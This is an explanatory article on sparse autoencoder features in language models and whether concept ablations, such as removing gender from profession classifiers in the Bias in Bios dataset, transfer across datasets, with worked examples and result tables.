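# Transfer of sparse autoencoder features and concept ablations across datasets

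## Sparse autoencoders, concept ablation and what it means for them to transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers train SAEs on language models because many of these directions correspond to concepts a person can name, such as a programming language or the gender of the person a text describes. In concept ablation, a researcher switches off the directions tied to a concept to see how the model, or a classifier built on top of it, behaves without them.

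Researchers usually choose the directions using one labelled dataset. They need separate tests to find out whether that choice still holds on other data or for a classifier trained for a different task. This question has several versions that sound alike but need different evidence.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it has one vector of numbers per token, called the activation $x$. Individual entries of $x$ seldom mean anything. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises the usual explanation, which is that the model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover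 those directions.

It has an encoder and a decoder. In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before comparing newer ones, the two steps are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,f + b_D$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The decoder turns the resulting list $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation $x$. The list is much longer than the activation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with 64 times as many entries as activation dimensions for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and eight times as many for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$, which penalises both reconstruction error and active entries. In practice, 20 to 200 of the thousands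 of entries are active on a token.

A feature, which many papers call a "latent", is one entry of that list together with its column in the decoder matrix. The entry, $f_i(x)$, is the feature's activation on the token, and the column, $v_i$, is its direction. The training objective has no term for gender or any other concept, so gender may end up in one feature, in thirty, or spread across features that also track something else. People name the features after training by looking at the texts on which they are active.

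The reconstruction is never perfect, and Marks and colleagues keep the leftover as an explicit error term:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b_D + \varepsilon(x)$$

Zero ablation of a set $S$ of features means setting their activations to zero in this sum. What the rest of the computation then receives is

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,v_i$$

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) describes the same operation for image models. The ablation subtracts exactly the feature's contribution from each token, and the later layers run on the result. A classifier applied directly to the ablated layer takes $x'$ as input, with no later layers to rerun.

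It matters for transfer that the subtraction in this formula scales with the activation, so the ablation does nothing on a token where the feature is inactive. Projecting the direction out of $x$, the other common form of concept ablation, acts on every token whether or not the feature is active. Li showed that the direction alone does not determine what an ablation does. Li copied each SAE, kept every direction in place and shuffled the encoder rows among the features, so that the same directions switched on for different tokens. Li then ablated each feature and its copy separately, and no pair's effects on the model's output agreed to within the chosen tolerance.

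Papers also differ in how they treat the error term. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows the practice of adding $\varepsilon(x)$ back after the ablation, so that only the targeted features change. However, any trace of the concept that the SAE failed to capture then stays in the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, instead attached their classifier to the SAE's output, which excludes the error term. Ablating the same features can therefore appear to remove more or less of the concept, depending on which convention a paper uses.

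### A classifier that learns the wrong thing

The classifiers in this literature are mostly linear probes. A probe takes an activation $x$ (for a whole text, usually an average over its tokens) and computes a score, $s(x) = p \cdot x + c$, whose sign determines the predicted class. Researchers fit $p$ and $c$ on labelled examples, typically by logistic regression, without changing the language model.

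The standard test bed is Bias in Bios, a dataset of 397,340 short professional biographies. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They took the profession label, one of 28, from the job title and a binary gender label from the pronouns. They then removed the first sentence, so that a classifier has to work out the job from the rest. In their invented example, the remaining text about a nurse called Nancy Lee still includes her degree, her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the word "she". Her clinical experience is good evidence that she is a nurse, but the pronoun is evidence only because most nurses in the data are women.

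Marks and colleagues tested a worst case of this. They trained probes on a set that held only male professors and female nurses, where gender predicts the label perfectly, and tested them on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. A link that holds in the training data but breaks where the classifier is used is called a spurious correlation. On the balanced set, the Gemma-2-2B probe got the profession right 67.7% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 81.9% of the time. In the worst of the four groups its accuracy was 18.2%, far below the 50% expected by chance. A probe trained on balanced data reached 95.0% overall and 93.1% in its worst group, so the activations did contain information about profession, but the biased probe had mostly learned gender.

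Concept ablation is meant to repair this failure. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues built on this set-up, ablates the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task. Other methods use a scoring rule to choose the features.

### Detecting a concept and removing it

A feature detects gender if its activation tells you whether a biography describes a woman. An ablation removes gender if the classifier's output no longer depends on it afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues call these the correlational and causal sides in their 2024 paper, and *SAEBench*, the evaluation suite that grew out of that work, tests them separately. The detection test trains a small probe on the one to five features most relevant to a concept and records the probe's accuracy. The removal test zeroes a chosen set of features and checks how a classifier's output changes. The removal test is harder to pass. One good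 feature is enough for detection, but, as Karvonen and colleagues explain, zeroing removes a concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a probe. Ablating the set $S$ changes the score to

$$s(x') = s(x) - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,(v_i \cdot p)$$

so each feature's share of the score is its activation times the overlap between its direction and the probe's. Take a probe for nurse (positive) against professor (negative), with invented figures. Feature A is active on "she" and "her" and adds 2.0 to the score of every woman's biography. Feature B is active on words like "husband" and "mother" and adds 0.6. Everything else, for a typical professor, comes to −0.5. A woman who is a professor scores 2.1, and the probe labels her a nurse. Feature A on its own is a perfect detector of women in this data. Zero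 it, and her score falls to 0.1: still a nurse. Only with B gone as well does she come out at −0.5, as a professor.

Real SAEs do this too. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a different feature, specific to that word, carried the first-letter information instead. When they ablated features one at a time on "short", ablating the word-specific feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. A researcher who ablated only the general S feature would have changed nothing on that word, and would have had little reason to expect this from an F1 score of 0.81.

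### Three claims about transfer

If a researcher picks a set of gender features using the professor and nurse biographies, and ablating them works there, "it transfers" could mean at least three things.

The most modest kind is frozen transfer to new data with the same label. The researcher keeps the feature list unchanged and applies it to other biographies of professors and nurses, such as ones from staff directories instead of general web pages. Success would mean that the features' link to gender is more than an accident of the first sample. If the researcher also reuses the old probe, a bad result could come from either the features or the probe, because probes can also fail to transfer. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a version of this for simple linear networks. A probe that separates squares from circles among red objects works on blue objects exactly to the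 extent that the shape direction is the same in both colours. If the cosine between the two directions is 1, the shape direction is fully shared; at 0 the red probe is useless on blue objects, and below 0 it points the wrong way. To test the features themselves, the researcher can train a new probe on the new data and ablate the old features upstream of it.

A stronger claim is frozen transfer to a new prediction task in which the same unwanted concept appears. The list still comes from professors and nurses, but the probe now has to distinguish surgeons from dietitians, and it can again use gender as a shortcut. This task requires a new probe, which makes transfer harder. The first probe may have relied almost entirely on pronouns, in which case a list chosen to fix it may contain little besides pronoun features. The new probe can use any other trace of gender that the list leaves in place.

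Then there is re-selection, where the researcher throws the list away and runs the same choosing procedure afresh on the new dataset. Much of what the literature reports as holding "across datasets" is of this type. The 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues reports that its findings replicate on a second dataset of Amazon product reviews, with product categories and star ratings in place of professions and gender. For each dataset they trained new probes and picked new features. The benchmark version of the test, spurious correlation removal, has the same structure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, lays out the steps: choose a target attribute and a spurious one, train a probe on data where the two coincide, find the features most associated with the spurious attribute in that data, ablate them, and measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back on balanced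 examples. (Chanin's audit also concludes that the resulting score is too unreliable for judging SAEs, which is a separate worry.)

Successful re-selection shows that the procedure works on more than one dataset. It is not evidence for either kind of frozen transfer, because the two feature lists could have no features in common. Re-selecting gender features also requires gender labels on the new data, or a person or language model to judge the candidates one by one. A frozen list could be used even where no such labels exist.

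Each of the three claims has a detection version and a removal version. If a gender feature is still active on women's biographies in a new dataset, the detection version of frozen transfer holds for it. Whether ablating the feature still fixes a classifier on that dataset depends on what other information the classifier can use.

### What changes between datasets

"A different dataset" is vague as well, and at least three separate things can differ.

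An ablation can fail to transfer when the new dataset expresses the same concept in different words. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the biographies and tested whether gender was still recoverable. They trained gender classifiers on 42,000 of the stripped texts, balanced by gender within each of 21 occupations, so that guessing would score 50%. A recurrent neural network scored 68.2%, relying most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". In the example of features A and B, A is inactive on the stripped texts, so ablating only A changes nothing, even though the concept and its label are the same. B still adds the 0.6 points that put the female professor in the wrong class.

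**The correlation between the concept and the label** is perfect in the set of male professors and female nurses and absent in the balanced set. Ordinary data falls in between. In the test portion of the full Bias in Bios dataset, 14.6% of surgeons are women, and a simple word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. A change in this correlation can make a frozen ablation look better or worse without any change in the features. For example, a probe trained on balanced biographies should rely little on gender, so zeroing gender features should barely change its accuracy, whether or not the ablation removed gender. If the new training set held only female professors and male nurses, the same pronoun feature would push the probe towards "professor" instead of "nurse".

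Whether a feature is a nuisance or legitimate evidence depends on the label. A feature active on "women" and "mother" is a nuisance when a classifier separates professors' biographies from nurses', but it is legitimate evidence when the classifier separates obstetricians from cardiologists, and ablating it there damages the classifier. *PULSE* (2026), which uses SAE features to find helpful demonstrations for a model's prompt, gives some measure of how often a feature's role flips between tasks. Of the features it used in exactly two datasets, 44.1% counted in favour in one and against in the other. The share with mixed signs was 60.9% among features used in three datasets and 75.0% among those used in all four. Assigning signs by fair coin toss would give 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so the signs agree more often than chance, but not by a wide margin. Usefulness as a demonstration is a more diffuse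 property than gender, so these figures may overstate the problem for a concept with clear verbal markers.

Few comparisons change only one of these. Going from biographies to product reviews changes the wording, the correlation and the label together, and the Amazon experiments also changed the unwanted concept. If a frozen list fails there, it is unclear which difference was responsible. Removing the pronouns from the same biographies changes the wording but keeps the professions and the proportions of men and women the same, so the result is easier to interpret.

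## How features for a concept are chosen on the first dataset

Researchers first choose a list of gender features on the source dataset, the labelled data they start from, before using it on new data. Each SAE that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M has 32,768 features, which is too many to read through. Researchers therefore score each feature, keep the ones that score highest, and often have a person or a language model remove the unsuitable ones. Only some of these scoring methods need gender labels, and the scores vary in how much they depend on the source dataset.

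### Comparing the two groups directly

The simplest score is the difference in a feature's mean activation between texts that have the concept and texts that lack it. The researcher averages each feature's activation within each text and then across each group, subtracts the mean for texts without the concept from the mean for texts with it, and ranks the features by the result.

Sparse probing trains a small classifier on the selected features. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a logistic regression to the feature with the largest mean difference, or to the top two or five, and measured its accuracy on held-out texts. With a single SAE for Pythia-70M, using five features instead of one raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.2% for the sentiment of Amazon reviews, from 71.1% to 80.5% for the programming language of a piece of code, and from 73.3% to 85.1% for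 the topic of a news article. So in this small model, the top feature contained only part of the SAE's information about these concepts.

Ranking features by difference in means has some weaknesses. A feature that averages 10 in one group and 9 in the other outranks a feature that averages 0.9 and 0, although the second may separate the groups far better. The ranking also misses differences in spread. A feature that is 1 for every man, 0 for half the women and 2 for the other half scores zero, because both groups average 1.

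In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried a score that does catch this, called Stylist, to find gender features in an SAE for CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. Stylist is the Wasserstein distance between a feature's values in the two groups, which measures how far one group's values would have to move to match the other's. In the example above it is 1. They compared Stylist with training a gender probe on all the SAE features at once and ranking the features by the size of their weights. They also compared it with correlating each feature with how well an image matched prompts like "a photo of a male", which needs no gender labels.

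Bărbălau and colleagues then applied the same removal step to the features from each method, projecting a single axis out of the image embeddings. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they measured how far the gender mix of retrieved images departed from the mix in the dataset, using KL divergence, where lower is better. The divergence was 0.114 with no removal, 0.056 with features from the probe and 0.035 with features from Stylist. The prompt-matching score failed to find the relevant features. Switching from the probe to Stylist, with everything else held fixed, lowered the divergence by a factor of about 1.6. They claim this advantage over the probe only for CelebA, and removing either set of features made hair-colour classification noticeably worse for the worst-off group.

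### The attribution score

A feature can differ sharply between men and women and still have no influence on a classifier, because its direction may be at right angles to the classifier's weights. The attribution score takes the classifier into account. Karvonen and colleagues define it in their 2024 paper as

$$I = (d \cdot P)(a_{pos} - a_{neg})$$

Here $d$ is the feature's decoder direction, $P$ is the probe's weight vector, and $a_{pos}$ and $a_{neg}$ are the feature's mean activations on the two classes. A feature contributes its activation times $d \cdot P$ to the probe's score, so $I$ is the difference between its average contributions in the two classes. If the probe is applied directly to the SAE's layer, zeroing the feature reduces the gap between the two classes' mean scores by exactly $I$. A feature with the same mean activation in both classes has $I = 0$, however much it contributes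 to the probe's score.

A probe trained on male professors and female nurses shows how the source dataset affects the choice of features, because the two classes differ in gender as well as profession. All the figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Feature | $d \cdot P$ | Mean on women / men, third-person biographies | $I$ | Mean on women / men, first-person text | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
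| Pronouns ("she", "her") | 0.5 | 2.0 / 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Family words ("husband", "mother") | 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.12 |

The pronoun feature has by far the highest score on ordinary biographies. People writing about themselves rarely use "she" or "her", so its score drops to 0.05 on first-person text and the family feature scores higher, even though the SAE and the probe are the same. A researcher who keeps only the top feature would pick a different one on each dataset, and the pronoun feature chosen on the biographies would have little effect on the first-person text.

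The source dataset also affects which features are chosen through $P$, since a probe trained on different data will have different weights. The weights can change even when the dataset doesn't. The biased Gemma-2-2B probe of Marks and colleagues mostly learned gender, but Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the same model with the same kind of biased set and found that they mostly learned profession. On balanced data, their probe's output matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. They found that the mix depends on training settings. With a large batch size, the match with gender fell below 55%, and a high learning rate made the strength and direction of the bias vary. The top features by attribution would probably differ between the two Gemma probes, even though the professions and the language model are identical.

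Researchers also have to decide how to treat the sign of a feature's score. Karvonen and colleagues ranked features by absolute value when they wanted to remove a bias, since features that push towards "professor" on men's biographies and features that push towards "nurse" on women's are equally part of the problem. For a related test on datasets with several classes, they kept only the features with the largest positive scores, because they wanted features that contribute to one class.

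### Attribution across many layers

The formula works only when the SAE and the probe are at the same layer. Marks and colleagues used SAEs at many points in the model, including the outputs of its attention blocks and MLPs (the two kinds of processing unit within a layer). A feature in an earlier layer affects the probe through the computation in between, so a dot product with the probe's weights doesn't give its effect.

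The direct way to measure that effect is to set the feature to zero, rerun the rest of the model and record how much the classifier's loss changes. The loss is $-\log C(y|x)$, where $C(y|x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct profession. Doing this separately for every feature is too slow. Using gradients is much faster, since one backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to many features at once. Multiplying each slope by the change that would bring the feature's activation to zero gives a rough estimate of the effect.

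The estimate is poor when the slope changes along the way. Take an invented classifier whose score for the correct label is $2a$, where $a$ is the activation of a single feature, currently 2. The loss is 0.02, and with the feature at zero it would be 0.69, so zeroing the feature really costs 0.67. But the classifier is already almost certain, so the slope at $a = 2$ is only −0.036, and the estimate comes to 0.07. Integrated gradients fix most of this by averaging the slope at several points between zero and the actual activation:

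$$\widehat{IE} = (0 - a)\cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a}, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9$$

where $m$ is the loss. In the example this gives 0.77, which is a little too high but of the right size. Marks and colleagues found that the single-slope estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest parts of the model, so they used the ten-point version.

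The selection procedure takes biographies with profession labels and a trained classifier, and outputs a list of features from different layers. It sums each feature's estimated effect over the tokens of a biography, averages these sums over biographies, and keeps every feature whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. It selected 67 features for the Pythia-70M classifier and 46 for the Gemma-2-2B classifier.

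### Choosing by the effect on the model's output

Another method ranks features by how much they change the language model's predictions. It needs no labelled classes or probe. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) amplifies one feature at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Its score, Δ Token Confidence, is the change in the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens. Features with the largest change in either direction rank highest.

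Wang and colleagues chose features for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activation so that the model writes about the feature's concept. A language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2, combining how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent prose. On Gemma-2-2B, the average grade was 0.133 with no feature selection, 0.233 with an earlier output-based selection score by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, and 0.328 with Δ Token Confidence. The order was the same on Qwen-2.5-3B (0.171, 0.292 and 0.399) and Gemma-2-9B (0.142, 0.255 and 0.289). The abstract gives the gain over the earlier score as 52.52%, but the gain calculated from these grades is about 30% on average across the three models. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of the ranked features and kept the best one for each SAE, which tends to inflate the result.

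A large effect on the output doesn't show which concept a feature represents, so for concept ablation someone still has to find out which of the influential features are about gender. This approach could also miss features that matter to a probe, because a probe is applied directly to the activation and can use information that barely affects the model's prediction of the next word.

### Separating gender features from profession features

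Choosing features by their attribution to a biased profession probe has a similar problem. The top features will include both gender and profession features, because words about nursing raise the probe's score for "nurse" just as "she" does. Ablating all of them would remove legitimate evidence of profession along with the gender shortcut.

In SHIFT, a person judges which features are relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues looked up their 67 Pythia features and 46 Gemma features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts where an SAE feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, leaving 12 and 3. They didn't need gender labels or have to know in advance that gender was the problem. They note that annotators may label the same feature differently, and that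 the labels may depend on the task.

Karvonen and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of a person to judge features, so that they could test many SAEs. For each feature, the prompt contained the five passages, out of 10,000 random web texts, where the feature was most active, and the five tokens it promoted most strongly. Claude rated from 0 to 4 how related the feature was to each concept. Because Claude often gave related features a 0, the researchers counted any feature rated 1 or higher as related.

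To check the judge, they labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where the ratings differed. After this, Cohen's kappa between judge and human was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both raters called half of the features related, they would have agreed on 72% and 79% of them. Agreement could well be lower on new features, because the prompt was adjusted to reduce disagreements on these examples. If the judge does not mark a gender feature as related to gender, the feature may stay in the classifier. If it does not mark a nursing feature as related to nursing, the ablation may remove useful evidence.

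Both kinds of judge have an advantage for transfer because their evidence comes from general text, not from the source dataset. Suppose one hospital's name happens to appear in many of the nurses' biographies. A feature for that name could get a high attribution score, but the web passages would show that it is unrelated to gender. However, a judge can only choose from the features that attribution has already put on the list, so it can't add a gender feature that was inactive in the source biographies.

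Karvonen and colleagues also selected features without a judge, by training a probe to predict gender itself and ranking features by their attribution to that probe. This takes seconds, but it requires gender labels and data in which gender doesn't always match profession. In a set of male professors and female nurses, the gender and profession labels are identical, so a probe trained there to predict gender would be the same as the profession probe. Marks and colleagues use selection with gender labels as a reference point for SHIFT and call it the feature skyline. They take the 55 or 43 features in their list that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set.

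| Selection rule | What the researcher needs | Gender labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, sparse probing, Stylist | Examples from both groups | Yes |
| Correlation with text prompts | Unlabelled images and a model that matches them to text | No |
| Attribution to the biased profession probe | Profession labels, then a judge | No |
| Integrated gradients across layers | Profession labels and SAEs at many points in the model, then a judge | No |
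| Attribution to a gender probe | Data in which gender and profession come apart | Yes |
| Effect on the model's output | Prompts, plus a way to tell what each feature represents | No |

The LLM judge seems to make little difference to how SAEs compare. When Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEs on bias removal with and without it, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. The judge also rated most of the features chosen through the gender probe as interpretable. But a correlation across SAEs doesn't show that the two methods choose the same features. And without the judge, an SAE with random weights did relatively well on their test with several classes. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because about 9,000 of its features were active at a time, in an activation with only 2,304 dimensions. So a high attribution score doesn't guarantee that a feature corresponds to any concept.

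### How many features to ablate

There is no settled rule for how many of the top-ranked features to choose. Marks and colleagues set a threshold on the estimated effect, so the number of features depended on the classifier and their judgement. Karvonen and colleagues took the top $N$ and raised $N$ until the scores of different SAEs differed significantly, which required more features in larger models. They call the best choice of $N$ an open problem. Their method makes sense for comparing SAEs, but researchers can't use it to work out how many features they need to ablate to remove gender.

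Gadgil and colleagues fixed the number at 20 and varied the SAEs. They combined eight SAEs into an ensemble in two ways. In naive bagging, the eight SAEs differ only in their random starting weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones left over. Either way, the researcher can choose from the features of all eight. They selected the 20 features with the highest attribution to a gender probe, ablated them and computed the score that Karvonen and colleagues had proposed for SHIFT:

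$$S = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

The three accuracies are those of the biased classifier after ablation, the biased classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias, and a negative score means it made the classifier less accurate.

| Model and professions | Single SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
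|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, professor / nurse | 0.626 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
| Pythia-160M, architect / journalist | 0.485 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | 0.406 | 0.415 | 0.594 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | −0.391 | −0.259 | −0.528 |

On the professor and nurse biographies, ablating 20 features recovered almost none of the lost accuracy in Pythia-70M but more than half of it in Pythia-160M. The two models had different types of SAE with different amounts of training, so model size may not be the reason. Still, ablating a fixed number of features is clearly not the same intervention in every setup. In Pythia-70M, Gadgil and colleagues found that scores generally rose as they ablated more features, for all four profession pairs they tested.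 This suggests that the 20 features didn't include all the gender features.

They suspect that redundancy explains why bagging did worst on Pythia-70M. Eight SAEs trained on the same data can each learn their own version of a pronoun feature, so the top 20 may be full of near-copies. Averaging makes this worse because each SAE contributes only an eighth of the ensemble's reconstruction. If all eight had learned the same features, ablating 20 of them would remove only as much as ablating two and a half features of a single SAE. Boosting produces fewer duplicates and scored higher than bagging on all four pairs.

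The number of features the classifier can use also affects which SAEs look best at detection. On Pythia-70M, bagging had higher average accuracy than boosting on three of four concepts with one feature. With two features, boosting had the higher average on all four, although many of the margins were small compared with the variation between runs.

Ablating more features does not always help, since each additional one may also carry information about profession. The negative scores for Gemma-2-2B show that ablating features with high attribution to gender can hurt the classifier. The size of these scores is hard to interpret because the score divides by the accuracy originally lost to the bias. If that loss was small, even a slight further drop in accuracy produces a large negative score. A researcher could try ablating different numbers of features and keep the number that gives the best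 accuracy on balanced data. But this uses the labels SHIFT is meant to do without, and it tends to overstate how well the chosen number works.

### Interpretable features and useful features

Human and LLM judges both favour features whose meaning is easy to recognise. Relying on their choices would be safe if these features also worked best when a researcher intervened on them. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026 version) tests a version of this assumption for steering on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

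A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to predict which held-out texts would activate the feature. The interpretability score reflects how often these predictions were right. Wang and colleagues compared each SAE's interpretability score with its average steering score and found a Kendall's tau of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering, compared with 50% expected by chance.

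The association was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative among the SAEs with about 520 and 820 active features, but neither value was distinguishable from zero with only 15 SAEs in each group. Interpretability may therefore be a better guide for very sparse SAEs than for dense ones.

In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues also tested whether more interpretable SAEs gain more from selecting features by Δ Token Confidence. The tau between interpretability and gain was −0.07, with an interval that included zero. They measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's score before selection, which makes a large gain harder for an SAE that already steers well. That alone could hide a real benefit of interpretability. In the 2026 version, however, they also report a correlation of about zero between interpretability and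 steering after selecting features this way.

These results apply only indirectly to gender ablation. They compare averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE is the better choice. In addition, steering adds a feature's direction even where the feature is inactive, so a feature that is inactive on many texts that express the concept could steer well but still be a poor choice for zero ablation.

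## What ablating the chosen features does on the first dataset

SHIFT is the best-known case of fixing a classifier by ablating SAE features. Marks and colleagues chose the features, ablated them and tested the result within Bias in Bios, so their experiment doesn't test transfer, but it does give a first clue about which features might transfer. Features that respond to many different signs of gender might still work on other texts, while features for the word "she" can only work on texts that contain it.

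### SHIFT on professors and nurses

The experiment starts from a linear probe on Pythia-70M, fitted only to male professors and female nurses. Of the 67 selected features, Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of the 55 is active on female-related words in women's biographies and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The features they kept include one for "RN", "nurse" and other nursing words.

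They then scored the original probe on the balanced set. In an optional last step, they fitted a new probe to the same biased biographies, with the 55 features still off, and scored it too. They did the same on Gemma-2-2B with 43 features. In the table, "gender" is the share of people whose gender matches the probe's output, counting "nurse" as "woman", so 50% means the output is unrelated to gender.

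| Model and measure | Biased probe | Random features ablated | SHIFT | SHIFT, then a new probe | Probe trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, profession | 61.9% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Pythia-70M, gender | 87.4% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-70M, worst group | 24.4% | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, profession | 67.7% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
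| Gemma-2-2B, gender | 81.9% | 82.3% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, worst group | 18.2% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The profession and gender percentages can add up to at most 150. An output that is right about profession is also right about gender for male professors and female nurses, who make up half of the balanced set, but wrong about gender for female professors and male nurses. The biased Pythia probe's two percentages add up to 149.3.

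The same reasoning gives the accuracy in each half. The biased Pythia probe was right about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. Ablation lowered accuracy slightly, to roughly 93%, in the first half, where gender had helped the probe, and raised it to roughly 85% in the second, where gender had caused errors. The new probe reached 95% and 91%.

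The new probe is the stricter test of removal because gender still predicts the label perfectly in its training data. The probe could therefore have relearned the gender shortcut from any clear trace the ablation left. Its predictions matched gender only 52% of the time.

For comparison, Marks and colleagues ablated random features, which had no effect. They also used the balanced labels to find the 55 neurons most responsible for the probe's gender accuracy, but ablating these raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%. Concept bottleneck probing reached 83.3%. This method gives the classifier only the similarities between a biography's activation and those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

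The feature skyline, which uses gender labels to choose the 55 features, tied with the human choice at 88.5%. SHIFT appears to have higher worst-group accuracy, at 76.0% compared with the skyline's 62.9%. However, the skyline's three figures can't all be right if the four groups are equal in size, because they would imply an accuracy above 100% for another group.

### Why the Gemma probe needed retraining

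On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT without the new probe seems to have partly failed. The output no longer tracked gender, but profession accuracy was only 76.0%, below the 90.2% from concept bottleneck probing. By the arithmetic above, accuracy must have been about 50% for one of the two groups that go against the stereotype and about 99% for the other. This suggests that the probe was now labeling too many people as nurses, or too many as professors, whatever their gender.

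Logistic regression fits a probe's offset while all the features still contribute to the score. Zeroing 43 of them can shift everyone's score in the same direction, which makes the fixed offset wrong. Fitting a new probe after the ablation corrects the offset, and here it brought accuracy level with that of the probe trained on balanced data.

The result also holds in a larger model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.1% with ablation alone and to 96.0% with a new probe, compared with 95.7% for a probe trained on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 23.4% to 67.9% and 90.3%, respectively.

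Yin and colleagues also tried a faster way to find the features, which took 107 seconds instead of 908. They fitted a sparse regression that predicts the label from the features of a single layer. They then picked out the gender-related features by hand, zeroed them and fitted a new probe, which reached 96.9%. But their baseline, sparse probing on SAE features, reached 95.0% on this model, so ablation did only slightly better than a simpler method.

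### SHIFT as a score for SAEs

Reading dozens of features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT in their 2024 paper as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which reports the share of the lost accuracy that comes back after ablation. With the figures for SHIFT on Pythia-70M, this is

$$\frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}} = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} \approx 0.86$$

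For Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives 8.3/27.3, or about 0.30, even though the ablation reduced the match with gender to 51.5%, slightly lower than on Pythia. With a newly trained probe, both models would score 1.00. SCR doesn't include retraining, so a low score can mean either that the concept is still there or that the ablation disrupted the probe in some other way.

The automated version also lacks one of SHIFT's attractions, which is that a researcher can discover a bias by inspecting the features. Karvonen and colleagues describe the benchmark version as choosing features with a probe for the unwanted concept, so the researcher must already know that gender is the problem. A good SCR score is therefore evidence that an SAE keeps gender and profession in separate features, but not that someone inspecting those features would have discovered the bias.

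In their 2025 benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues ablated between 5 and 500 features and focused on the results for 20. Most types of SAE scored lower as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and ablating more features didn't remove this pattern. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into more, narrower features.

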